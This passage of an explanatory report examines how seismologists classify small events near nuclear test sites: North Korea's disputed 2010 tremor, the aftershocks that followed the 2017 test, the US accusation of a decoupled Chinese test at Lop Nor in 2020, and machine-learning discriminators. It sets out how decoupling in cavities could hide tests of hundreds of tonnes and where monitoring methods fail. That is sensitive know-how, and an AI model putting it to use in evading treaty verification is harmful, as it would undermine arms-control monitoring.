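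The classifier labelled all 24 training events correctly, but Kim and colleagues estimated its error rate at 0.57 per cent by fitting a bell curve to each group. The averages of the two groups lie about 5.1 standard deviations apart, so the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations from each, and 0.57 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Like Ericsson's Lillehammer figures, the rate is an estimate from the tail of a curve fitted to a dozen events.

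### Why one event received both labels

MDJ had no usable recording of the 2010 tremor because another signal arrived at the same moment. Kim and colleagues therefore applied their MDJ classifier to two stations of the Dongbei network, a temporary set of seismometers just north of the Korean border. It correctly identified the 2006 and 2009 tests there and labelled the tremor an earthquake. They also read Zhang and Wen's SMT ratios off the published graph. Those ratios covered only vertical motion, whereas the formula above uses motion in all three directions, so Kim and colleagues used a version of the classifier fitted to vertical ratios at MDJ. That version also labelled the tremor an earthquake.

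The same recording at SMT supported both labels. Zhang and Wen had no fixed rule for classifying the tremor, and gave most weight to the frequencies at which it differed from the earthquakes they compared it with. They argued that the high P/S ratio of a very small explosion appears only at higher frequencies than that of a large one. Kim and colleagues had a fixed rule, and pointed out that four chemical explosions of similar magnitude had higher ratios than the tremor. But they acknowledged that above 11 Hz the tremor's ratios at the Dongbei stations rose towards those of explosions.

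Kim and colleagues' weakest assumption was that a classifier trained at one station would work at others, and it held up poorly when they tested it. They trained a second classifier on six earthquakes and six explosions recorded by another temporary network in China, then applied it to the MDJ recordings. It labelled all 12 explosions correctly but called about half of the earthquakes explosions. When they applied the MDJ classifier to the temporary network's recordings, it recognised all six earthquakes but missed two of four explosions. They blamed poor recordings and uncertainty about what some of the events were. That may be right, but the recordings of the 2010 tremor were also poor. They wrote that they were not claiming to have rigorously proved the tremor was an earthquake, only that it appeared to be one, based on more data and a more objective analysis than Zhang and Wen's.

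They hoped to repeat the work with earthquakes and explosions recorded by the Dongbei stations. *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) did this, using machine learning to find reference events in the network's data and checking them against satellite images. It classified the tremor as an explosion. It also concluded that discriminants vary with magnitude, noise and station, so analysts should classify an event separately at each station.

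| Study | Stations used for the label | Reference events | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wen, 2015 | SMT | 2 nuclear tests and 3 earthquakes at the same station | Explosion |
| Kim and colleagues, 2017 | Two Dongbei stations, SMT and one other | 12 explosions and 12 earthquakes at MDJ | Earthquake |
| *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence*, 2025 | Dongbei network | Earthquakes and explosions found in the network's own data | Explosion |

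The location is also in dispute. Kim and colleagues put the tremor 4 to 10 km south-west of the 2009 test, while the 2025 study put it within 2 km. A greater distance would help explain why the monitoring system's own stations missed it, since matching works best on events from nearly the same spot. Kitov and Rozhkov searched April and May 2010 at KSRS and USRK, using both tests and aftershocks as patterns, and found nothing. They estimated that they could detect events down to about magnitude 1.5, the size of the tremor, so their failure to find it is weak evidence of what it was.

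The radioactivity is also inconclusive. De Geer's estimate of the yield is at least 17 times larger than 2.9 tons. Zhang and Wen suggested that a partly decoupled explosion could explain the difference. Kim and colleagues objected that decoupled explosions usually have even higher P/S ratios than ordinary ones, while this tremor's were low. They also said that an estimate of a yield this small is uncertain by perhaps a factor of five, far more than Zhang and Wen's margin.

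The tremor's timing is harder to dismiss. In 2013, before anyone had reported the tremor, one group used the xenon measurements to date the supposed explosion to a 52-hour period, and the tremor falls within it. Kim and colleagues searched two years of recordings for similar signals from near the site and found no others. If such a tremor occurs once in two years, the chance of one occurring in a given 52-hour period is about 1 in 340.

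The reliability of that figure depends on the choice of period, and other analyses had proposed different periods. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015) objected that the evidence looked like coincidences that someone could collect for any randomly chosen day. On 12 May, for example, a North Korean newspaper had announced a success in nuclear fusion. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) reviewed satellite images, which added to the suspicions but were inconclusive.

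The event's classification remains unsettled. Better seismic methods have changed it twice, and each study used a different set of reference events. Kim and colleagues thought that this kind of conflict between seismic and radioactive evidence could justify an on-site inspection, which the treaty will allow only once it enters into force.

### After the 2017 test

About eight and a half minutes after the explosion of 3 September 2017, a second event shook the site. Seismologists now think rock fell into the cavity left by the bomb. The Vienna centre measured this collapse at mb 4.1, about the same as North Korea's first nuclear test. A collapse is neither an explosion nor an earthquake, so a classifier with only those two labels cannot label it correctly.

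A magnitude 3.6 earthquake followed on 23 September, and a Chinese agency at first identified it as an explosion. In *Location and Identification of Seismic Events Around North Korean Nuclear Test Site*, Kim, Schaff and Richards (2018) applied an updated version of the MDJ classifier to the collapse and 12 later events, the last in February 2018. The classifier's calculated error rate was 0.47 per cent, but it labelled two of the 13 events as explosions. At that rate, two or more such errors would occur in only about one in 600 sets of 13 events.

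One of the two errors occurred because the event began 23 seconds after another and their waves overlapped. More worryingly, an earthquake on 9 December 2017 scored as an explosion, while one 26 minutes later from almost the same spot scored as a typical earthquake. Their recordings looked very alike, but the first had unusually high P/S ratios between 6 and 9 Hz, the band the classifier uses. An alarm that relied on MDJ alone would have falsely reported two nuclear tests in just under two months, but averaging the ratios from two or three stations corrected both labels.

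The earthquakes continued into 2021. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) counted more than 20 between January and October of that year, and about 100 in all. Most were below magnitude 3 and could be detected by only two stations of the monitoring system, while the Vienna bulletin requires three. Weak signals like these can also raise suspicion of hidden explosions with very low yields. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) considered that possibility for small events after the tests of 2013 and January 2016, but concluded that they were aftershocks.

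On 17 September 2026, Xingli Fan of Chengdu University of Technology and colleagues published a much larger count in *Science*. They found 1,399 local earthquakes in data from 2008 to 2025, some of it from stations only 80 to 200 km from the site. According to Phelan, nothing comparable appears in Korean earthquake records since 1904. Aftershocks of tests in Nevada and Kazakhstan usually died away within days or weeks, but around Mount Mantap earthquakes became more frequent and spread as old faults became active. Fan and colleagues warned that earthquakes years after a test "may complicate attribution and blur distinctions between explosion-related and tectonic events."

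Dando, Kohler and colleagues (2025), of the Norwegian centre NORSAR, also found earthquakes continuing long after the tests, in five main clusters. They described the site as historically inactive. Before September 2017, a clear signal from under Mount Mantap was therefore very probably a nuclear test, whatever its P/S ratio. The location is now much weaker evidence of a test, so analysts have to rely more on the waves themselves.

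The same change affects any classifier fitted to the earlier data. At an error rate of 0.47 per cent, 1,399 earthquakes would produce about seven false alarms. At the rate of two in 13 that Kim, Schaff and Richards observed at MDJ, they would produce about 215. Thirteen events are too few to establish the true rate, and many of the 1,399 were probably too small for MDJ to record well. But the 0.47 per cent rate came from earthquakes recorded between 1994 and 2014, up to about 200 km from the site, and nobody had reason to expect the new ones to resemble them. This is another case of distribution shift, in which the explosions that the classifier was meant to find changed the earthquakes around them.

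Adding the new earthquakes to the training data would help, but the earthquakes have also changed over time. Among the 13 events of 2017 and 2018, the first seven produced similar waves, and the last six matched them less well. There are only six explosions to train on, all from one mountain, and the most recent took place before most of these earthquakes.

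## The disputed event at Lop Nor on 22 June 2020

American officials have accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The public evidence is a seismic signal roughly 20 times weaker than the one from North Korea's smallest test. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had hidden the test by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, and was preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. The State Department had voiced concerns about Lop Nor, China's test site in Xinjiang, since 2019, but according to Liang, DiNanno's speech was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test-ban treaty.

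Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT, which he placed 720 km away at Lop Nor. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything except "a singular explosion", and thought the data did not fit mining blasts or an earthquake, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Yeaw would not give a yield, and he declined to tell Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, whether the government had any intelligence beyond the public seismic data.

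Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States had invented it as a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno referred to that announcement just before he accused China. The connection is a reason to examine the American claim carefully, but it is not evidence about what happened in 2020.

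### Two statements from the treaty organisation

On the day of DiNanno's speech, Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban treaty organisation (CTBTO), said that its monitoring system had detected nothing "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time in question, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding (CTBTO, 2026). In a second statement on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events at 09:18 GMT, 12 seconds apart. The system can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far below that level, so Floyd said that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

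Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, thought it unclear why Floyd first reported no sign of an explosion and then announced two events. The statements are compatible because an event can be detected without being identified. A sensitive station can pick up a signal much too weak to show what caused it. Such a signal would not normally qualify for the Vienna centre's bulletin.

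But the first statement was easy to misread. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez searched several geological databases, found no seismic event at the site that day, and quoted Floyd's first statement as confirmation. "No event consistent with a test" could mean that the evidence pointed away from a test, or only that no event was strong enough to look like one. Only the second meaning fits what Floyd said on 17 February, because nobody can rule out an explosion without being able to assess the event's cause.

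The Vienna centre published one event in the region that day. It came 80 minutes after the alleged test and had an mb of 3.87, which Kitov considered too strong for the two to be confused. Rodgers and Bermudez found what must be the same event in the US Geological Survey's catalogue, at magnitude 4.1 and about 200 km from the test site.

### What one station can show

NORSAR in Norway independently found a small signal from the Lop Nor region at 09:18 GMT. The P waves were strong compared with the S waves, as they often are after an explosion. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look the same, particularly when only one good station has recorded them, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and could be natural.

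The earthquakes after North Korea's 2017 test give a rough idea of how much an analyst can conclude from one station. Using only the Chinese station MDJ, a classifier labelled two of 13 events as explosions, although none of them was. If a single station makes this mistake for the same share of earthquakes at Lop Nor, and every real explosion there has a high P/S ratio, then a high ratio is 6.5 times as likely after an explosion as after an earthquake. An analyst who gave an explosion a 1 per cent chance before seeing a high ratio should raise that to about 6 per cent. To end up 95 per cent sure, the analyst would have to be about 75 per cent sure beforehand.

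An error rate based on thirteen events at a different site is unreliable, and the true rate for Lop Nor could be much lower or higher. Still, to justify his confidence, Yeaw would need either much clearer seismic evidence than NORSAR found or a strong prior reason to expect a test. He may have had such a reason from secret intelligence, but outsiders cannot check it.

Analysts also have no known explosion of similar size to compare with the signal. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) counts ten nuclear tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. Even the smallest moved the ground about 140 times as much as the 2020 event. Norwegian seismologists raised the same problem about the 1997 Kara Sea tremor, because an explosion's P/S ratio can depend on its size.

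The location is uncertain too. The treaty organisation gave coordinates of 40.65° N, 89.22° E for one event and 41.08° N, 89.63° E for the other. Osugi puts both well over 100 km from the test site. They are roughly 870 km from the station at Makanchi, a village in eastern Kazakhstan, about 150 km farther than the distance Yeaw gave. At the wave speeds used earlier for the Kara Sea tremor, the extra distance would add about 15 seconds to the delay between the P and S waves.

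In 1997, a similar distance between the event and Russia's test site undermined the accusation against Russia because data from several stations gave consistent locations. The 2020 event lacks such agreement, and NORSAR warned that its location "cannot be tightly constrained". The coordinates are therefore weak evidence in China's favour, but the public data gave Yeaw no firm basis for placing the event at the Lop Nor test site.

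### Two events 12 seconds apart

Closely spaced shocks can come from an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or from earthquakes, according to Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). A collapse would fit Yeaw's description of a single explosion. The Berlin research institute SWP favoured this explanation in *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (August 2026). It described the two events as clearly distinguishable explosions beneath the test site, but then interpreted the second as a collapsing cavern. The treaty organisation had called them only "seismic events", and SWP concluded that the evidence was inconclusive.

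After North Korea's 2017 test, the probable collapse came about eight minutes later and, as the Seismological Society of America reports, less than 200 metres from the explosion. The twelve-second gap at Lop Nor is much shorter, but the delay before a collapse is not fixed, and one example cannot rule out a quick collapse.

The distance between the two events is more informative, because a collapse has to happen where the explosion did. The treaty organisation's coordinates for them are about 59 km apart, which would rule out a collapse if they were exact. But the errors in both locations are probably large enough that the events could have happened in the same place.

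Better recordings could test the idea. At any given station, the delay between the P and S waves should be almost the same for two events from the same cavity. The first motion of the ground should differ, because an explosion pushes the rock outward and a collapse lets it fall inward. But a signal this weak may not show the first motion clearly, even at a station much closer than 720 km.

### What decoupling could hide

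In an ordinary underground test, the device is packed tightly in rock, and the blast crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and pushes on them with less pressure. If the rock withstands that pressure without breaking, it springs back and sends out much weaker waves. This idea, called decoupling, dates from 1959. The National Research Council judged in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) that, apart from testing below detection levels, decoupling and hiding a test among mining explosions were the only evasion methods that deserved serious discussion.

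According to the 2012 report that Liang cites, the most effective decoupling on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was, and the expected factor in hard rock is 20 to 40. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor suitable for decoupling because the site is built into a salt lake, but China's earlier underground tests there were in granite and other rock. A salt lake also differs from a salt dome, which is a thick underground body of salt, so the hard-rock factor is probably the better guide.

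If the 2020 event was an explosion without decoupling, the formula that seismologists used for North Korea's test site gives a yield of exactly 10 tonnes for a magnitude of 2.75. According to SWP, the State Department also estimated 10 tonnes. Dando first spoke of perhaps tens of tonnes, and NORSAR later gave a range of 3 to 15 tonnes. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude changes the yield by a factor of 2.5, so these estimates do not really conflict. The table shows them multiplied by the decoupling factors.

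| Yield without decoupling | Hard rock, factor of 20 | Hard rock, factor of 40 | Salt dome, factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 60 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |
| 30 tonnes | 600 tonnes | 1,200 tonnes | 2,100 tonnes |

NORSAR's range therefore allows for a hidden explosion of 60 to 600 tonnes in hard rock. A decoupled explosion of more than a kiloton could produce a signal that looks like 30 tonnes, which is in line with Dando's remark that decoupling could conceal hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton. According to the 2012 report, explosions of 100 tonnes to a kiloton could help China improve its weapon designs, while smaller ones would be useful mainly for safety tests and simple low-yield devices.

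These factors apply only if the tester builds a good cavity. Kitov puts the necessary radius at about 20 metres for one kiloton, which means removing roughly 33,000 cubic metres of rock. For 400 tonnes the radius would be about 15 metres. Long, tunnel-like cavities are easier to dig, but in experiments with chemical explosives they reduced the signal by a factor of only five to ten. A tester who expected a factor of 40 and achieved only five would make a 400-tonne explosion look like one of 80 tonnes instead of 10. Radioactive gas could also escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test even if the seismic signal did not.

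SWP argued that the event was probably nuclear because an explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes, the larger estimate, would be bigger than the chemical explosions in experiments that the treaty allows. This argument is circular, because the event only reaches 200 tonnes if someone was trying to hide it. It also fits poorly with SWP's suggestion that the cavern collapsed. Decoupling works best when the walls do not break, so a cavern that fell in after 12 seconds may not have muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 or more.

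Without decoupling, the signal fits about 10 tonnes of chemical explosives. An explosion of that size need not be nuclear. In October 2023, Los Alamos National Laboratory and its partners detonated 16.3 tonnes of chemical explosives in an underground chamber in Nevada.

On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off another chemical explosion in Nevada to study decoupling. It used seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and samplers for tracers placed with the explosives. The NNSA (2026) plans to use the data to check its models and improve its detection algorithms. It also repeated the accusation that China had conducted a decoupled test in 2020. Measurements from a known charge can show how strongly a particular cavity muffles an explosion, but they may not apply well to different rock at Lop Nor, and they cannot establish whether there was a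 cavity there.

### Searching the records with template matching

Kitov searched for the alleged test with template matching, the technique that found small aftershocks of North Korea's tests. The software slides the recording of an earlier event, called a template, along the new data and at each moment calculates how similar the two are:

c = Σ(x × y) / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x is the template and y is a stretch of new data of the same length. The result is 1 if the two have exactly the same shape, even if one is much smaller, and near zero if they are unrelated. Two events in almost the same place produce similar recordings because their waves pass through the same rock, so the recording of a tiny event can look like a scaled-down copy of the recording of a larger one.

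In artificial random noise, the method can find a copy of a signal even when the copy is only about a tenth as strong as the noise. Detection is harder in real noise, especially during an aftershock sequence, when the noise consists of many similar signals. Two researchers at a Lawrence Livermore research centre estimated in 2020 that templates from old nuclear tests might let the treaty's network detect new explosions of a few tonnes at the same sites.

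Kitov knew the date of the alleged test but not the hour, so he searched from 21 to 23 June. He used 76 earlier events from the centre's reviewed bulletin as templates and covered the area between 38° and 45° N and 84° and 93° E. The software found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had reviewed the candidates, so some may be false.

Twenty of the 30 events occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, whereas an even spread over the day would have put about 11 in those hours. Most were in places with a history of seismic activity. Kitov thought mining and other industry had probably caused the majority. If his times are in GMT, those hours run from 2 p.m. to 11 p.m. Beijing time, which fits blasting in the afternoon but less clearly fits work late in the evening. The alleged test, at 5:18 p.m. Beijing time, also falls within that period.

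Kitov did not identify any of the candidates as the alleged test, and his method could easily have missed it. At stations in the region, a template detects only events within several kilometres of the original event. Even if every template had a range of 10 km, all 76 together would cover only about 4 per cent of the search area. At very distant stations, templates have a range of tens of kilometres, but an event of magnitude 2.75 would probably be too weak for those stations to record.

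None of the templates is likely to come from a nuclear test, because Kitov's regional catalogue begins in 2003 and China's last announced test was in 1996. A template from an earthquake may fail to match an explosion, even one at the same spot, because the two produce different proportions of P and S waves.

A match would have suggested only that the new event was close to an old one, and an analyst would still have had to determine its cause. The location suggested by a match can also be unreliable. The search found the mb 3.87 event that was already in the bulletin, but placed it relatively far from the location the analysts had calculated.

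### The earthquake of February 2022

On 27 February 2022 an event of mb 4.8 occurred about 25 km north-west of the tunnels at the Lop Nor test site, much closer to them than the coordinates published for the 2020 events. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, could still identify it as a natural earthquake. It moved the ground more than 100 times as much as the 2020 event, so they had useful recordings from central Asia and as far away as Alaska.

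Researchers located the event together with past nuclear tests whose positions were well known, which reduces errors shared by events in the same area. They then modelled the complete seismic waves to find out how the rock had moved. In the best fit, the rock changed almost entirely in shape rather than volume, and simple slip on a fault made up 72 per cent of the source. An explosion should have a large outward component, like the 60 per cent that an earlier study found for North Korea's 2009 test.

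The model also put the source 20 to 25 km deep, far below any tunnel or borehole that could hold a bomb. Reflected waves recorded in Alaska supported that depth. The fault movement fit the local landscape and previous earthquakes in the region, and the recordings looked more like those of earthquakes than of Chinese nuclear tests. Any one of these findings could be wrong, but only a very unlikely combination of errors would make an explosion look like this.

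| | 22 June 2020 | 27 February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2.75 | 4.8 |
| Useful recordings | One good station | Stations in central Asia and Alaska |
| Depth | Unknown | 20–25 km |
| Movement of the rock | Unknown | Slip on a fault |
| Cause | Disputed | Earthquake |

The strength of a signal at one station can also be misleading. In the 2022 case, the waves were comparatively weak in China, Europe and Australia, probably because an earthquake sends more energy in some directions than in others. An analyst with recordings from only those regions might badly underestimate the event.

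### What would settle the matter

More recordings would help most in identifying the 2020 event. SWP reports that national monitoring stations also detected it, and Chinese stations may have better data because they are closer. Recordings from several directions would let seismologists locate both shocks, average the P/S ratios and perhaps estimate the depth. A depth of 20 km would rule out a test. A shallow source with high P/S ratios at several stations would make an explosion much more likely, though not necessarily a nuclear one.

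Radioactive particles or gases from the right place and time could link the event to a nuclear explosion. Osugi noted that nobody had announced detecting any. New air samples would be useless now because any radioactive xenon would have decayed long ago, and finding nothing in the old samples would not rule out a Chinese nuclear test.

Satellite images have done little to settle the dispute. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant changes, but China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in the same tunnels without leaving visible signs. Other images show new construction at Lop Nor in recent years, but similar work has taken place at the American and Russian test sites. The Novaya Zemlya case also shows how easily activity at a site can lead analysts to expect a test.

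Under the treaty, one country can ask another to explain a disputed event, directly or through the treaty organisation. Osugi also suggests that China could announce large chemical explosions in advance, which the treaty encourages for blasts of 300 tonnes or more. Such announcements might prevent other disputes, but a chemical explosion of about 10 tonnes would be far below that threshold.

If the country that asked for the explanation was not satisfied, it could request an on-site inspection. Inspectors could look for an underground cavity and drill for radioactive debris, some of which would still be there after six years. They would need a better location first, because the treaty limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 km apart. One inspection could not cover both published locations, or either of them together with the test site.

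None of these procedures is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States. Voluntary visits could replace some of the procedures, but SWP reports that China and Russia declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the Nevada site.

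## Machine-learning classifiers trained on earthquakes and explosions

Seismologists have no recording of a known nuclear explosion at Lop Nor as weak as the disputed event of June 2020, but they can measure the event's P/S ratio and reason about it from physics. A machine-learning classifier depends far more on past examples, because it learns to tell earthquakes from explosions using recordings that people have labelled. In most recent studies, the labelled explosions are quarry blasts and chemical charges from the western United States. Researchers report accuracies above 90 per cent on such data, but recordings of a secret nuclear test could look quite different.

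### From a recording to a label

Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, trained several classifiers for Washington and Oregon that sort recordings into earthquakes, explosions, background noise and "surface events" such as rockfalls and avalanches. They recommend QuakeXNet, which starts with 100 seconds of ground motion in three directions. Software filters out vibrations below 1 Hz and above 20 Hz, rescales the recording so that strong and weak events have similar amplitudes, and cuts it into overlapping pieces about five seconds long. It then calculates how much energy each piece has at each frequency, producing a spectrogram, which plots energy by time and frequency.

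QuakeXNet is a convolutional neural network, which means that it slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as a burst of high-frequency energy. Later layers apply more filters to these responses and so pick up longer patterns, such as a strong burst followed by a weak one. The last layer produces a score for each of the four classes, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

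p(class) = exp(score of that class) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose the scores are 3 for an explosion, 1 for an earthquake and 0 for the other two classes. The explosion then gets a probability of 81 per cent and the earthquake 11 per cent, so the program labels the event an explosion.

The filters begin as random numbers. During training, the program compares its probabilities with the correct label for each example and adjusts the filters slightly to make that label more probable. After many passes through the data, the filters respond to the patterns that best separate the classes.

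A seismologist who uses the P/S ratio knows in advance why explosions should have higher values, and may need to fit only one number, the decision threshold. QuakeXNet has 70,708 adjustable numbers and can use any pattern that separates the training examples, even if it is unrelated to the physics of the source. When Kharita and colleagues trained random forests on a list of chosen measurements, the hour of day was one of the most useful. The hour helps in Oregon because quarries blast during working hours, but it would be a poor clue to a bomb that a government could set off at any time.

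QuakeXNet's inputs did not include the hour of the event. Kharita and colleagues found that for earthquakes, its output depended mainly on the S waves at 5 to 15 Hz in the spectrogram. For explosions, it depended mainly on the P waves at 1 to 5 Hz and the long tail of waves that followed. This pattern fits quarry blasts, which are shallow and often consist of many charges fired in quick succession. But a nuclear test is a single, deeper explosion, and the North Korean tests differed most clearly from their aftershocks at higher frequencies. The network may therefore have learned to recognise quarry blasting better than explosions in general.

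This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it is used on. The type of event can change, as in this example, or the region can change, as Ericsson found with his older discriminant. A change in the proportions of the classes alone can also make a classifier perform badly in use, even if it did well in testing.

### The Pacific Northwest comparison

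Kharita and colleagues had about 200,000 recordings of more than 70,000 events from 2002 to 2022. Analysts at the regional seismic network had labelled the events by hand. None of the explosions was nuclear. For the main test, Kharita and colleagues set aside 2,000 recordings of each class and made sure that no event was used in both training and testing. The most accurate network labelled 94 per cent correctly, QuakeXNet 92 per cent and the best random forest 89 per cent. On another 10,000 recent events from the same region, the most accurate network identified 93 per cent of the explosions.

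That network did much worse on unfamiliar data. It often labelled landslides and avalanches from a worldwide catalogue as explosions, and it confused explosions less than 50 km from a station with surface events. Kharita and colleagues added 1,866 recordings from the worldwide catalogue and 2,502 of nearby explosions to the training data. The retrained network handled the worldwide surface events better but still struggled with nearby explosions, whereas the original had the opposite weakness. QuakeXNet adapted better to both. However, the nearby explosions came from the same region as the original training data, so Kharita and colleagues did not test any network on explosions from a new region. They cite a 2024 study by Maguire and colleagues, whose networks were about 90 per cent accurate at single stations in unfamiliar parts of the United States.

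All these tests used roughly equal numbers of each class. Kharita and colleagues also tested the retrained QuakeXNet on 33,719 earthquakes and 3,490 explosions, matching the proportions in the regional catalogue. It labelled 87 per cent of the earthquakes and 84 per cent of the explosions correctly. The other 13 per cent of earthquakes came to 4,528 events, more than all the explosions in the test, and QuakeXNet labelled most of these earthquakes as explosions.

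If "most" means anything from just over half to all, then between 44 and 61 per cent of the events that QuakeXNet labelled as explosions were earthquakes, according to the catalogue. If earthquakes and explosions were equally common, the same error rates would make only 7 to 14 per cent of the explosion labels wrong. The catalogue contains mistakes, but even if a fifth of the misclassified earthquakes were really explosions, at least a third of the explosion labels would still be wrong. The Pacific Northwest has about one explosion for every ten earthquakes. Nuclear tests are much rarer, so a far higher share of alarms would be false in a search for them.

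### Seven classes and 138 test events

Kassa and Dugda (2025), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification*, used a set of 460 events that included 160 nuclear tests. They divided the events into seven classes, trained seven types of classifier on 70 per cent of the events and tested them on the remaining 138. The best, a random forest, classified 93.5 per cent of the test events correctly. The last column of the table is calculated from the success rates they published for each class.

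| Class | All events | Test events | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 160 | 50 | 50 |
| Generic explosion | 74 | 15 | 15 |
| Chemical explosion | 60 | 19 | 19 |
| Generic earthquake | 138 | 45 | 41 |
| Felt earthquake | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| Damaging earthquake | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Collapse | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The overall accuracy depends mainly on the large classes. If the random forest had mislabelled all nine events in the three smallest classes, its accuracy would have dropped only to 90.6 per cent. A program that labelled every event a nuclear test would have scored 36 per cent, slightly better than the 34.7 per cent of the weakest classifier in the study. The test data included only two collapses, too few to show how well the method recognises this type of event, which caused confusion after North Korea's 2017 nuclear test. The three earthquake classes are also odd, since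 whether people felt an earthquake depends on who was nearby as well as on the source.

The random forest found every explosion, but it also labelled four of the 54 earthquakes and collapses as explosions, a false-alarm rate of about 7 per cent. It called three of them chemical and one generic. It did not label any earthquake as nuclear, but with so few events, the true rate of that error could still be as high as 5 per cent. (The paper's text gives the nuclear class a precision of 86 per cent and the chemical class 100 per cent, while its table has them the other way round. Only the table's version fits the overall accuracy.)

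The more serious problem is that the data set has columns for latitude, longitude, depth, time, date, catalogue numbers and two magnitudes, but none for the shape of the waves. The United States carried out almost all its underground tests in this part of the country at one site in Nevada, and stopped in 1992, so a classifier could do very well by learning where and when the tests took place. There is strong reason to suspect that this happened, but Kassa and Dugda did not publish a breakdown of which columns mattered. They also divided the events at random, so explosions from the same few valleys almost certainly ended up in both the training and the test data.

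The classifiers were not tested on another region. A fair test would be to hold back every event from one test site, train on the others, and exclude location and date from the inputs. A random forest that had learned to identify explosions by the Nevada site's coordinates would be useless in Kazakhstan or North Korea.

### Adding the P/S ratio to a neural network

In 1990, three researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used a neural network to separate nuclear explosions in Nevada from earthquakes, and the network was right 97 per cent of the time. The researchers chose its input measurements themselves, based on the strength of different waves at different frequencies. In *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to combine this kind of physical knowledge with a network that learns directly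 from the recordings.

Kong and colleagues used data from four research projects in Nevada, Wyoming, Washington and southern California. Scientists there had recorded nearly 300 earthquakes and set off 90 underground chemical explosions, only five of them in the Nevada project. None of the explosions exceeded magnitude 2.3, and the data included no nuclear tests. Each explosion had many recordings, and the team cut each recording at 21 random starting points, which gave them 178,059 explosion examples. This teaches a network not to depend on the exact start time, but it adds no new explosions.

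The classifier has two branches. One is a convolutional network that reduces each recording to 128 numbers, and the other takes the P/S ratio at 10 to 18 Hz. A final layer combines the two outputs into a probability that the event was an explosion. Kong and colleagues compared this design with each branch on its own.

The performance measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen explosion scores higher than a randomly chosen earthquake, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On test data from the training regions, the network alone and the combined classifier both reached 0.99, while the P/S ratio alone reached 0.872.

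A classifier with an AUC of 0.99 can still miss many explosions at the low false-alarm rates that monitoring needs. If the scores for earthquakes and explosions followed bell curves with the same spread, it would identify about 58 per cent of explosion recordings while misclassifying one in 1,000 earthquake recordings. With an AUC of 0.872, it would identify about 7 per cent. Averaging over several stations could improve both figures.

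Kong and colleagues then trained on three regions and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each region. The network alone was much less accurate in a new region, while the P/S ratio lost only a little accuracy. The combined classifier also lost considerable accuracy but was still the best of the three.

Explosions produce a high P/S ratio for a physical reason that holds in every region, although local geology changes the exact values. The patterns that a network learns may depend on a particular rock formation or set of stations and stop working elsewhere. This is a good reason to build physical discriminants into a classifier. But the experiment only tested transfer from one part of the western United States to another, using small chemical explosions, and a nuclear test in Asia would be a much larger change.

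### Combining discriminants with gaps in the data

Many seismic events lack some of the measurements analysts want. *Bayesian Event Categorization Matrix Approach for Explosion Monitoring* (Koermer, Carmichael and Williams, 2025) describes a method, first released in 2024, that can learn from such incomplete records.

For each type of event, the method estimates the average value of every discriminant, how much it varies and how it rises and falls with the others. It then applies Bayes' rule:

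P(type | measurements) ∝ P(measurements | type) × P(type)

The first factor on the right is how well the measurements fit that type of event, and the second is how common the type is. An older version of the method from 2007 could learn only from events with complete measurements. The Bayesian version fills each gap with thousands of plausible values, based on the event's other measurements and similar events, and averages the results. For a new event, it uses whichever measurements are available.

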